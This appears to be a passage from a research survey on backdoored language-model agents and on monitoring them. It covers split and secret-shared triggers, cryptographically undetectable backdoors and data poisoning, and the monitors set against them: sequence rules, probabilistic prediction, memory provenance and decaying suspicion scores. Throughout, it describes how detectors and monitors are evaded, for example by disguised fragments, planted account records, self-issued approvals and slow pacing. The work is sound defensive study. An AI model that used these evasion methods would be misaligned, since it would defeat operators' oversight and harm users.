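Hu and Wang found the same pattern with a detector they had not built. AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, comes with a neural network trained to detect prompt injection. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 when they only cut the attack into fragments, but fell to about 0.50 when they also made each fragment look harmless. In that case, the attack fragments received an average score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for ordinary tool results, and the detector caught none of the attacks even at a threshold that allowed 10%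 false alarms. Detection recovered when a monitor scored how the fragments fitted together.

These results show that particular checks failed, but Hu and Wang never estimated the total variation distance, so we can't rule out that a different check would have succeeded. A high AUROC proves that the inputs differ, but a low one may only mean that the check measured the wrong feature. Even the AUROC of 0.60 for natural sentences implies a distance of at least 0.10, unless it is a chance result.

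Two other results from Hu and Wang show how much detection depends on the choice of check. In a separate experiment, each fragment contained a piece of readable program code. The statistical check still did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50, but a simple check for code scored 1.00. Hu and Wang rely on AgentDojo for evidence that a strong detector can fail too.

The second result comes from a test that varied the number of fragments. With two, three or five fragments, the single-fragment check had an AUROC of 0.000, meaning it ranked every attack as less suspicious than every benign case. A useless check would score about 0.5. A defender who also flagged unusually low scores could therefore have caught all of the attacks. With ten fragments, the check worked in the intended direction and caught 90% of attacks. The natural-looking fragments in this test were clearly distinguishable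 from benign text.

### From split payloads to split triggers

Hu and Wang call their attack a distributed backdoor, but they split a payload rather than a trigger. The fragments contain the harmful code, and the attack doesn't need a hidden rule in any model's weights. Their bound also applies to a split trigger because it holds for any two distributions of inputs, but the detection rates they measured may not carry over.

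Trigger parts could well be harder to catch than payload fragments. A trigger part only has to be something the model can recognise, such as the word "gift", whereas a payload fragment has to carry enough information to rebuild a piece of code, and some of that information may be visible. An attacker can also use trigger parts that reveal nothing about the trigger when read alone, but this usually requires some form of encryption.

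However, a backdoored agent eventually has to act, and a check may catch an action that looks wrong by itself, such as the password theft in *SilentCall*. In a chain of triggers like that of Qiu and colleagues, a check could catch such an action as early as the first part. The shopping agent that buys expensive boots is harder to catch this way because many customers want expensive boots.

### A high score can come from the length of the run

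Benchmark scores can mislead a defender who is choosing a monitor. Hu and Wang examined R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded agent runs that tests whether a monitor can recognise unsafe behaviour. They trained a classifier that received only the length of each run. It reached an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier given the full runs.

The shortcut also worked on subject areas outside the classifier's training data, where it scored 0.895. When Hu and Wang matched the lengths of the attacks to those of the benign runs, the score of a detector that relied on length fell to 0.500.

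A monitor that scores 0.94 on R-Judge may therefore have learned little about attacks. This matters for triggers made from ordinary facts, such as the date or a discontinued item, because they don't necessarily make the run longer. Benchmark users can easily test for this problem by scoring a classifier that sees only run length on the same runs.

A monitor can also miss an attack because it never receives the attacker's text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes a test in which the monitor received the name and arguments of each tool call but not the result, which contained the attacker's text.

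## What does encryption add to a trigger in several parts?

When the parts of a trigger are ordinary words, each part reveals a little about the trigger. A request that mentions a gift is slightly more likely to come from the attacker than one that doesn't. Cryptography can produce parts that reveal nothing when read separately. But these parts often look out of place, and they need something to combine them before they have any effect.

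### Two strings that mean nothing alone

Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented secret sharing in 1979. It divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of shares reveals the secret and any smaller number reveals nothing.

The simplest version uses exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which compares two strings of bits place by place and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The attacker fixes a secret 8-bit value $s$. For each attack, the attacker picks a new random string $a$ and computes a second string, $b = a \oplus s$. If $s$ is 00001111 and $a$ happens to be 10110010, then $b$ is 10111101. The trigger condition is

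$$T = 1 \text{ if } a \oplus b = s$$

The strings $a$ and $b$ are each equally likely to take any of the 256 possible values. If harmless inputs also contain random 8-bit strings in the same place, the total variation distance between an attacked input and a harmless one is zero. The bound on single-input checks then implies that no check that receives only one of the strings can beat flagging inputs at random, even with unlimited computing power.

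The pair is very different. In an attack, only 256 pairs are possible, each with probability 1/256. Two independent random strings can form 65,536 pairs, each with probability 1/65,536. The distance is therefore

$$256 \times \left(\frac{1}{256} - \frac{1}{65{,}536}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.996$$

A monitor that receives both strings and knows $s$ can catch every attack while flagging one harmless pair in 256.

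A monitor also has to identify which strings to pair. A run with 20 random strings contains 190 pairs, and a monitor that tried them all would flag about half of harmless runs. Longer strings solve this, because an accidental match among 190 pairs is extremely rare at 32 bits.

A single attack gives no information to a monitor without $s$, since any pair of strings is consistent with some value of $s$. But the attacker reuses the same $s$, so an investigator with records of several attacks could combine the strings in each record and get the same result every time.

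Shamir's method also allows a threshold, such as any two of three shares. In that case, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, while one share leaves every height possible. For a threshold of $k$ shares, the method replaces the line with a curve that $k$ points determine. The real method uses a finite set of numbers, so that every secret stays equally likely to someone with too few shares. Tong and colleagues borrowed the threshold from secret sharing for their chat-model backdoors, but not the secrecy, because each part was a fixed name or string that appeared in every attack.

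That repetition helps a defender, who can filter a word that appears in every recorded attack but in few ordinary requests. With long random shares, ten recorded attacks contain 20 different strings, and blocking all of them does not stop the next attack, because it uses new strings.

Shares are more fragile than words, though, because changing one bit of either string changes the result. A program that shortens or rewrites old observations would probably disable a trigger made of shares, while a mention of a gift could easily remain in a summary.

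### Secret parts can still look odd

The distance of zero for a single string depends on the assumption that harmless inputs also contain random strings. If few do, a check can flag every random string.

A share would be easy to spot in a request for walking boots, because such requests almost never contain random strings. It is more likely to go unnoticed in web pages and tool results, which often contain order numbers, tracking codes and file identifiers, provided that it has the same length and format as those.

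Hu and Wang's experiments show that hiding a fragment's meaning is separate from making it look normal. Some of their fragments were in hexadecimal, which writes data with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f and which anyone can decode. Their statistical check on a single fragment perfectly distinguished these from benign text. A secret share written in hexadecimal would look just as strange, even though its meaning would be completely hidden.

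Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *DemonAgent* that their attack on agents, which uses several encrypted backdoor fragments, succeeded in nearly 100% of cases with a detection rate of 0%.

### Something has to combine the parts

Two shares have no effect until something compares them, and that comparison has to happen somewhere a defender may be able to inspect.

The model could compare the two strings itself, but both would then have to be in its context at the same step, so a complete transcript would contain them. If the model compared them in its written reasoning, the transcript would show that too. If it compared them internally, the only trace of the rule would be in the weights, which are much harder to read.

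A tool, such as one that runs code for the agent, could combine the strings instead. The log would then contain a call with both strings and the result that the agent acted on. The code around the model could also combine them, and the operator can read that code or compare it with a clean copy.

The fixed value $s$ has to be stored somewhere too. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers where a backdoor can keep such a key. Any defender who has the system prompt can see a key stored there, while a key in the weights is harder to find. The attacker could also keep the key on an outside server that the system contacts to check each input. Kaneko leaves that case out of the theory because the defence is to control network connections.

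Hu and Wang's attack ends with an agent that joins the fragments into a program. One of their defences decodes and checks the joined text just before it runs. A split trigger may not offer a similar point for a check, because the model doesn't have to rebuild any text from the parts.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Secret sharing hides the trigger from someone who has only one part. An attacker may also want to hide the backdoor from someone who has the whole model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible in some cases. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

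They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A polynomial-time test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual mathematical definition of feasible. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

The proofs cover black-box defenders, who can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, and white-box defenders, who also have the weights.

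Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any classifier that a black-box defender cannot detect. They use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The backdoor activates if the signature is valid; otherwise, the model gives its normal answer. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

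This backdoor is also hard to copy, because someone who has watched it work on many inputs still can't produce a new valid signature. The backdoor resembles one with a two-part trigger, since the message and the signature have to match, but both parts are in one input.

A white-box defender may be able to find the signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it. The defender would then know that the model has a backdoor but could not activate it.

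Goldwasser and colleagues proved a separate result for white-box defenders, who can see all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No feasible test can distinguish the tampered network from an honest one. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much modern cryptography does. The proof for another type assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

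This white-box backdoor is easy to copy, because the attacker activates it by adding the same key to every input. It also may not give the attacker much advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, someone without the key can feasibly outperform the attacker who has it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker with enough control can give a classifier certain backdoors that no feasible test detects. They conclude more broadly that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions, but their proof doesn't show this for backdoors learned from poisoned data.

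The white-box proof also doesn't apply to a pre-trained language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a precise standard for what an honest model looks like. Pre-trained models have no such standard. Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks in July 2026, but their networks still need a fixed random first layer, and their backdoor makes it possible to find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, not to trigger hidden behaviour.

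Two other lines of work come closer to language models. One uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide its workings without changing its behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs. The other, from 2024, builds cryptographic operations directly into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no feasible search can find an input that activates that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but a defender may still detect that the backdoor is there.

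The theorems concern tests that try to find the backdoor without seeing it triggered, so they don't rule out catching an agent's harmful action once the backdoor is triggered.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it appears. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

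The attacker chooses a normal function $f$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $D$. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but almost always agrees with $f$:

$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which pair it received. The defender has the full description of the function it receives but doesn't know the original function.

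The trigger has to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the normal and backdoored functions could be symmetric, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

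The defender wins by relearning the function from many small random samples of its answers. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. The backdoor changes so few answers that most samples contain no changed answers, so most predictions follow the normal function.

A rough calculation from the constants in the proof shows that if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. Large neural networks are far more flexible, and Kaneko notes that the VC dimension makes bounds of this kind loose for current language models. With a VC dimension of 8 billion, the guarantee would be no better than guessing unless the backdoor changed fewer than about one answer in 240 billion.

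This strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a polynomial-time defender can do. If a feasible algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, a feasible defence exists too, but the reverse is not always true. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions, they found a defence faster than any learning algorithm, at least when all inputs are equally likely. An exception that affects very few inputs must come at the end of a long series of questions, so the defender flags any input that needs unusually many questions.

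If one-way functions and obfuscation are possible, there is no feasible defence for a class as broad as all reasonably small circuits. The attacker changes one of a program's answers and obfuscates the program to hide the change. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, but that a trained model could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, because nobody can work out how it operates.

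The game leaves out much of what matters for agents. A real attacker chooses the trigger, and an agent produces long, partly random sequences of actions that often have no single correct answer. A date trigger fits the game especially badly, because a random draw from real inputs could never contain the trigger before the date, and afterwards the trigger affects far more than a tiny share of inputs. The positive results therefore don't provide a working monitor for language-model agents, and the negative result doesn't prove that one is impossible.

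### What poisoned data can teach a model

Most of the agent backdoors in the earlier sections came from poisoned training data, which neither set of proofs specifically covers. Kaneko's October 2026 paper addresses this case for backdoors whose trigger rule affects training only through the labels that mark which examples should produce the hidden behaviour.

If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model the trigger rule, then the training procedure is an algorithm that learns the rule from 1,000 examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If no feasible algorithm can learn a rule, the defender can't learn it, but the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

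The exclusive-or trigger gives no protection against this defender, because anyone who knows the type of rule and has one complete pair of strings can calculate $s$ immediately. Secret sharing hides the trigger only from people who see just one part.

Kaneko tested the argument on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the learnable rule, the trigger is present if the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, each number is multiplied by its own secret weight, the results are added, and the trigger depends on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to show the hidden behaviour, and the defender trained another copy of the same model to detect the trigger. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would score 50%.

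| Model | Learnable rule: attacker / defender | Hard rule: attacker / defender | Hard rule: attacker on its own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% / 91% | 51% / 48% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% / 86% | 50% / 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% / 85% | 50% / 51% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% / 93% | 51% / 50% | 87% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of the training examples but failed on new ones. An attacker who wants a cryptographically strong trigger therefore needs a method other than training, such as editing the weights directly or adding code outside the model.

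The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger. Access to the weights doesn't provide them, as Kaneko acknowledges, and an attacker who strikes once leaves only one example. The theorem also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

Another experiment measured how hard those examples are to get when a trigger has several parts. The trigger was a set of one to ten fixed strings that all had to appear in the same message. With correctly labelled examples, the defender needed about as many as the attacker to reach 95% accuracy. On a scale where each step roughly triples the number of examples, the defender needed at most one step more.

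Kaneko then withheld the labels and used PICCOLO, a program that searches a model for text likely to activate a backdoor. The defender tried PICCOLO's suggestions on the backdoored model and labelled each one according to the model's response. For triggers with one or two parts, the defender needed no extra examples. For three to eight parts, the defender needed about three times as many. With nine parts, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten parts, most runs did.

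These results are probably better than a real defender could expect, because the search used the exact response the backdoor was meant to produce and the strings were the same in every triggered message. Kaneko didn't test the search on parts that change with each attack, as secret shares do, and a search for fixed strings would probably do worse on them.

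## Does it help to show a monitor the whole run?

A check that reads one message at a time can miss a split trigger because each message contains only one part of it. A monitor given the whole run receives every part, but this helps only if the evidence is in a form it can interpret. Hu and Wang tested separately how access to the whole run and the form of the evidence affect detection.

### All the fragments, still encoded

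They ran their attack, which splits harmful code into natural-looking fragments, 50 times on an agent built on Qwen2.5-14B. They then compared monitors that received increasingly large portions of each run, with alarm thresholds set to allow false alarms on 5% of benign runs.

| Monitor | What it works from | Attacks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on single fragments or visible data flows | Part of the run | 0 |
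| Search for program code | All fragments, joined but not decoded | 0 |
| Search with standard decoders | All fragments, plus the output of common decoding methods | 0 |
| Search by a language model | All fragments, plus the model's guesses at what they hide | 6 |
| AgentDojo's prompt-injection detector | The full run, not decoded | 10 |
| Gate that has the encoding family | All fragments, correctly decoded | 50 |

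The search for program code failed because the joined text still looked like ordinary prose. The attack scored 0.013, below the alarm threshold of 0.061. The standard decoders failed because the attack used none of the encodings they cover.

The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked whether the fragments hid something and proposed up to five reconstructions. It flagged 76% of the attacked runs as suspicious, but also 34% of the benign ones. Its reconstructions stopped only six attacks, while random alarms at a 5% rate would have stopped two or three. The highest-scoring reconstruction came from a benign run.

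AgentDojo's detector probably blocked ten attacks because of surface features of this encoding. When Hu and Wang switched to the encryption from *DemonAgent*, no monitor without decoding blocked any of the 50 attacks, while the gate again blocked all 50.

The gate decodes the joined fragments just before the agent runs them, and blocks the result if it is a program that sends data out. It can decode them because the researchers specified which family of encodings the attack used. A real defender would rarely have that information, and an attacker could change the encoding. Hu and Wang therefore treat the gate as an upper limit on how many attacks a monitor could stop if the decoding problem were already solved, not as a product that an operator could install.

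### A monitor that learns what normal runs look like

A defender who doesn't know the encoding might train a monitor only on benign runs and have it flag anything unusual. Hu and Wang built such a one-class monitor, which scored features of the joined text, such as the density of code-like words. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.874 on attacks whose fragments contained readable pieces of code.

That figure overstates how useful the monitor would be to an operator. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught only 25% of attacks, and at 1% it caught 6%. The wider view may also have been unnecessary, since a simple check for code in one fragment had scored 1.00 on these attacks.

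Almost all of the monitor's success came from measuring the density of code. Without that feature, its AUROC fell to 0.465, slightly worse than guessing. Coding agents routinely handle real code, so Hu and Wang also tested a code-structure score on benign runs that contained code. Its AUROC fell to 0.090. The benign runs scored 0.897 on average and the attacks 0.600, because whole working programs look more like code than the scattered pieces in the attacks do. Catching 95% of the attacks would have meant flagging 96% of the benign runs.

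The gate still separated the two groups perfectly, but it would need a higher alarm threshold. On runs without code, any threshold above 0.12 gave no false alarms. A threshold just above 0.12 would block much ordinary programming work.

The one-class monitor also depended on the hidden payload being code. When the payload was a harmful instruction in plain English, a stricter version of the monitor scored 0.406, compared with 0.956 on code.

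### A split trigger may leave nothing to decode

Decoding can't help with a split trigger made of ordinary words, because there is no hidden text to recover. A monitor with the full transcript can read both the gift and the discontinued item, but it doesn't have the attacker's rule that this pair activates the backdoor.

Looking for rare combinations doesn't solve the problem. A run that mentions 50 different facts contains

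$$\frac{50 \times 49 \times 48}{6} = 19{,}600$$

combinations of three. Many of them will be rare, even in a harmless run. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever three facts appeared together for the first time would probably flag almost every long run.

Seeing the whole run helps a defender who already knows the trigger rule, for example from an earlier incident. Other defenders can ignore the trigger and judge the agent's actions.

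### Rules over a sequence of actions

Reading a password file and sending a message are each usually harmless, but sending a message after reading the file may be harmful. A monitor that judges sequences has to remember earlier steps, but it can do this without storing the whole run.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines a monitor as a set of states with two functions, one that gives the next state after each observation and one that gives the monitor's verdict. Dai and colleagues used much the same kind of machine to describe their backdoor.

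Take the rule that an agent must not send anything outside the company after reading a secret unless the user has approved it. Three states are enough:

| Current state | The agent reads a secret | The user approves a send | The agent tries to send something outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Move to "Secret read" | Stay | Allow |
| Secret read | Stay | Move to "Approved" | Block and stay |
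| Approved | Move to "Secret read" | Stay | Allow once, then move to "Secret read" |

In this version, each approval covers one message, and reading another secret cancels it.

The coding agent in *SilentCall* sends the computer's stored settings to the attacker when the year is 2026. When the agent reads the settings, the monitor moves to the "Secret read" state. When the agent tries to send them, the monitor blocks the action. The table doesn't use the date, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise the trigger. It would still block the action if the trigger had three parts or took effect on the tenth task.

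The monitor still has to classify each action correctly. If one terminal command both reads the settings and sends them, a monitor that gives each command a single label may miss either the read or the send. The monitor also needs to be able to stop the action. Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions: every action with an effect passes through the gate, the gate's record of completed actions is accurate, the gate rejects every forbidden action, and a rejection or a monitor failure stops the action. A single unmonitored network connection breaks the first condition.

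Rules also miss harm that nobody has described. The shopping agent that buys the most expensive boots breaks no rule about secrets, and a price limit would help only if the user had given a budget. The turn-number backdoor that shortens a chatbot's answers from the ninth turn uses no tools, so a monitor of tool calls cannot detect it.

In a small experiment, Ferrando showed that a monitor's rules affect which unsafe requests it stops. An agent handling computer incidents made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked the order and timing of approvals and backups, along with a yes/no label for secret content. Another checked the text and destination of outgoing reports. Each stopped four of the six unsafe requests on its own, and together they stopped all six without blocking a safe one. Ferrando wrote both the scenarios and the rules, so the perfect result is weak evidence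 of how well the monitors would stop unexpected attacks.

### How sequence rules did on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested sequence rules on a much larger scale. They wrote the rules in a formal language that can specify what must have happened before an action, and how recently. They then checked recordings from published benchmarks against the rules using MonPoly, an existing program built for this purpose. No agent ran during the study, so the results show when an alarm would have sounded, but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

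Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted data, switched off a protection, moved money, sent information outside, or changed a setting or device. On AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). At that rate, an operator with 10,000 benign runs a day would get about 2,900 false alarms.

The rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, each a series of innocent-looking tool calls that leads to a harmful one. STAC contains no benign runs, so it can't show how often the rules raise false alarms.

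In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the last harmful call. In another 17.7%, the alarm came only at that call. Some of the early alarms may have been luck, because the rules also react to legitimate payments and emails that happen to come first.

These results provide little evidence about whether remembering a sequence helps. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the condition "unless approved" never held. The rules therefore flagged every action of the five kinds, just as a simple list of forbidden actions would have. On banking tasks, where both attackers and customers move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

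Kekatos and colleagues then wrote two rules that did depend on earlier steps. The banking rule allowed a payment only if the payee had already appeared in the account data:

$$\square\, \forall p\, \big(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{known}(p)\big)$$

Here $\square$ means "at every step", $\forall p$ means "for every payee $p$", and $\blacklozenge$ means "at this or some earlier step". The other rule allowed emails only to people already in the user's contacts or calendar.

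| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office tasks: anything sent outside without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office tasks: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The more precise rules caught fewer attacks but also raised fewer false alarms. How much they improved is uncertain, because GPT-4o had only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign office runs. Across recordings from all the models, the payee rule removed false alarms from 75 of 700 benign banking runs, or about 11%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o alone. For office tasks, the recipient rule removed them from 37 of 1,376 runs, or under 3%.

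A rule that relies on earlier steps can fail if an attacker changes the record of those steps. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that looked like an account record naming the attacker, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the payee rule. A similar line let 99% of the flagged office runs pass. They fixed this by accepting a name only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The same planted lines then got no runs past the monitor, and the detection and false-alarm rates did not change.

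All the attacks in these recordings were prompt injections or chains of tool calls, not backdoors. A backdoored agent can choose its own lookups, so it might get around the fix by looking up a page that the attacker controls and then paying the account it finds there. To prevent this, the monitor would have to trust only certain sources, such as the bank's own records.

Approvals have the same weakness. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool for confirming deletions and then deleted data. The monitor counted the tool call as an approval and raised no alert. A call the agent makes itself is weak evidence that a person agreed, and a backdoored agent could learn to make it every time. As Ferrando points out, a model's statement that something is approved doesn't count as approval. The monitor should get evidence of approval from the user or from a system the agent can't write to.

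Recordings that include both user approvals and labelled attacks would allow a fairer test of such rules. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve its actions. In τ-Bench, customers talk to the agent throughout, and Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before an action that changed data in 52.5% of 1,980 recordings. But τ-Bench contains no labelled attacks, so they could not measure detection on it.

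### Predicting an unsafe state

A sequence rule acts when the agent attempts a forbidden action. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, tried to give earlier warning by estimating where a run is heading. Their system reduces each moment of a run to a few yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often each combination of facts follows another. It then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state $s$ and intervenes if

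$$\Pr(\text{no unsafe state from now on} \mid s) < \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold chosen by the operator. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

They tested it on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
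| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest version prevented most unsafe outcomes but also blocked most of the work. A warning let far more of the work get done and still prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes. It works only if the model acts on it, though, and a backdoored model might not.

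The system also gave early warnings in a driving simulator, where neural networks and ordinary code drove the car. Its longest average warning before a collision was 38.7 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised false alarms on all the safe drives. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its longest average warning was 15.8 seconds.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test a backdoored agent, and a backdoor would undermine the way their monitor makes predictions. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that the agent will behave as it did in the recordings. Suppose an agent has read a secret 200 times and never sent it outside, and three other next states are possible. With ProbGuard's correction for unseen events, which adds one to each count, the estimated chance that it sends the secret next is

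$$\frac{0 + 1}{200 + 4} \approx 0.5\%$$

If the recordings come from before the trigger date, the estimate will still be 0.5% on that date, when the true chance is close to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that delayed or history-dependent behaviour can make the predictions wrong. Adding the date to the monitor's facts would help only if some recordings also showed what the agent does on that date.

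The monitor might still help if the hidden behaviour takes several steps and passes through states that are risky for any agent. It would then react to those states without having predicted the backdoor. A simple rule against entering them might work just as well.

### Records of who wrote a memory and what used it

If the three-state monitor restarted with each session, it would miss Dai and colleagues' main attack. Their agent reads the file in one session, copies the information into memory, and sends it two sessions later. Because the agent never opens the file in that last session, the monitor would still be in "No secret read" and would allow the send.

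The monitor therefore needs a record that stays with the memory entry. The record could contain:

- who or what wrote the entry, such as the user, the agent or a tool
- the session and task in which this happened
- which files, messages or earlier entries the agent had read by then
- which later sessions loaded the entry, and what the agent did next

In this attack, the entry from the third session would carry a label showing that the agent wrote it after reading a private file. When the program loads the entry in the fifth session, the monitor can start in "Secret read" and block the send. An investigator can also trace the blocked message back through the records to the copied file, and then to the note that started the attack.

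The label has to stay on information even after the agent rewords it. Hu and Wang's data-flow check failed once the visible link between source and action disappeared, and a model can easily hide such a link by paraphrasing a note. A cautious system would put the label on everything the agent writes after reading a secret, regardless of wording.

If an agent loads all its notes into every prompt, as in Dai and colleagues' tests, one labelled note would start every later session in "Secret read", and every outside message would need approval. Loading only the notes a task needs would reduce the number of approval requests, as would letting a trusted person remove labels that no longer matter.

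A monitor needs to know where an entry came from, not just how old it is. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that a monitor should trust a contact only if it existed before the current session. A backdoor that works across sessions can pass this test by saving the attacker's address on Monday and using it on Thursday. The record of who added the contact would reveal the problem.

Dai and colleagues did not test such records as a defence. The nearest evidence comes from a 2026 experiment by Ferrando on keeping separate histories for separate incidents. With separate histories, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. A monitor that could not tell which approval belonged to which incident let one unsafe report through, and one that received no record of approvals blocked both safe reports. The tests were small and scripted, and involved neither a backdoored model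 nor stored memory. They support the idea that a monitor needs a record of where its evidence came from, but they can't show how often such records would stop a real backdoor.

### What does watching the whole run cost?

False alarms add up when a monitor gives a verdict at every step, as they do with single-input checks. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of harmless 100-step runs will have at least one. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per step, which would probably make the monitor miss more attacks. A monitor that gives one verdict at the end avoids this problem, but by then the agent may already have sent the passwords.

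Context length is a separate cost for monitors that use a language model. Suppose a run has 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each. Reading it once takes 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each step has to process

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 10.1 \text{ million}$$

tokens, about 50 times as many. Storing intermediate results can reduce the computation. Summarising old steps shortens the text too, but the summary may leave out the mention of a gift that was half of the trigger.

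A monitor that keeps only a state avoids most of this overhead. Ferrando measured a delay of about 0.3 milliseconds per tool call with one monitor and 0.9 milliseconds with eight. Those monitors returned a fixed answer immediately, so the figures cover only the surrounding software. ProbGuard took less than 50 milliseconds per decision on household tasks when it had calculated the probabilities in advance.

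A monitor with a memory also needs a policy for forgetting. Some monitors keep a suspicion score that fades with time. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied what happens to such scores when agents work at different speeds. In a simple version, the score after action $i$ is

$$s_i = \min\left(1,\; s_{i-1} \times 2^{-\Delta t/150} + 0.15\,e_i\right)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds since the last action and $e_i$ is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise. The score halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm sounds at 0.7.

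Modgil replayed 20 recordings of agents fixing software. With no time between actions, the alarm came on in every run and then stayed on almost continuously. With 60 seconds or more between actions, it never sounded. The formula explains the silence. If every action produced an error, the score would level off at

$$\frac{0.15}{1 - 2^{-\Delta t/150}}$$

which is only 0.62 for a gap of 60 seconds. Above about 52 seconds, no number of errors can set off the alarm. An operator could therefore disable the monitor without noticing, just by moving the agent to a slower system or adding a step that waits for human approval.

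A score that fades per action instead of per second gave the same alarms at every speed, but it sounded too often, about 26 times in a typical run, when runs had only 25 to 59 actions. Sounding the alarm only when the time-based score first crossed the threshold reduced the number to at most two, but these alarms still didn't match the moments when human reviewers would have stepped in. The recordings contained no attacks, so the study is evidence about alarm timing, not attack detection.

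Fading scores work particularly badly for delayed triggers. With a half-life of 150 seconds, only a sixteenth of the evidence remains after ten minutes. If the next part of the trigger arrives on another day, the evidence from the first part has effectively disappeared.

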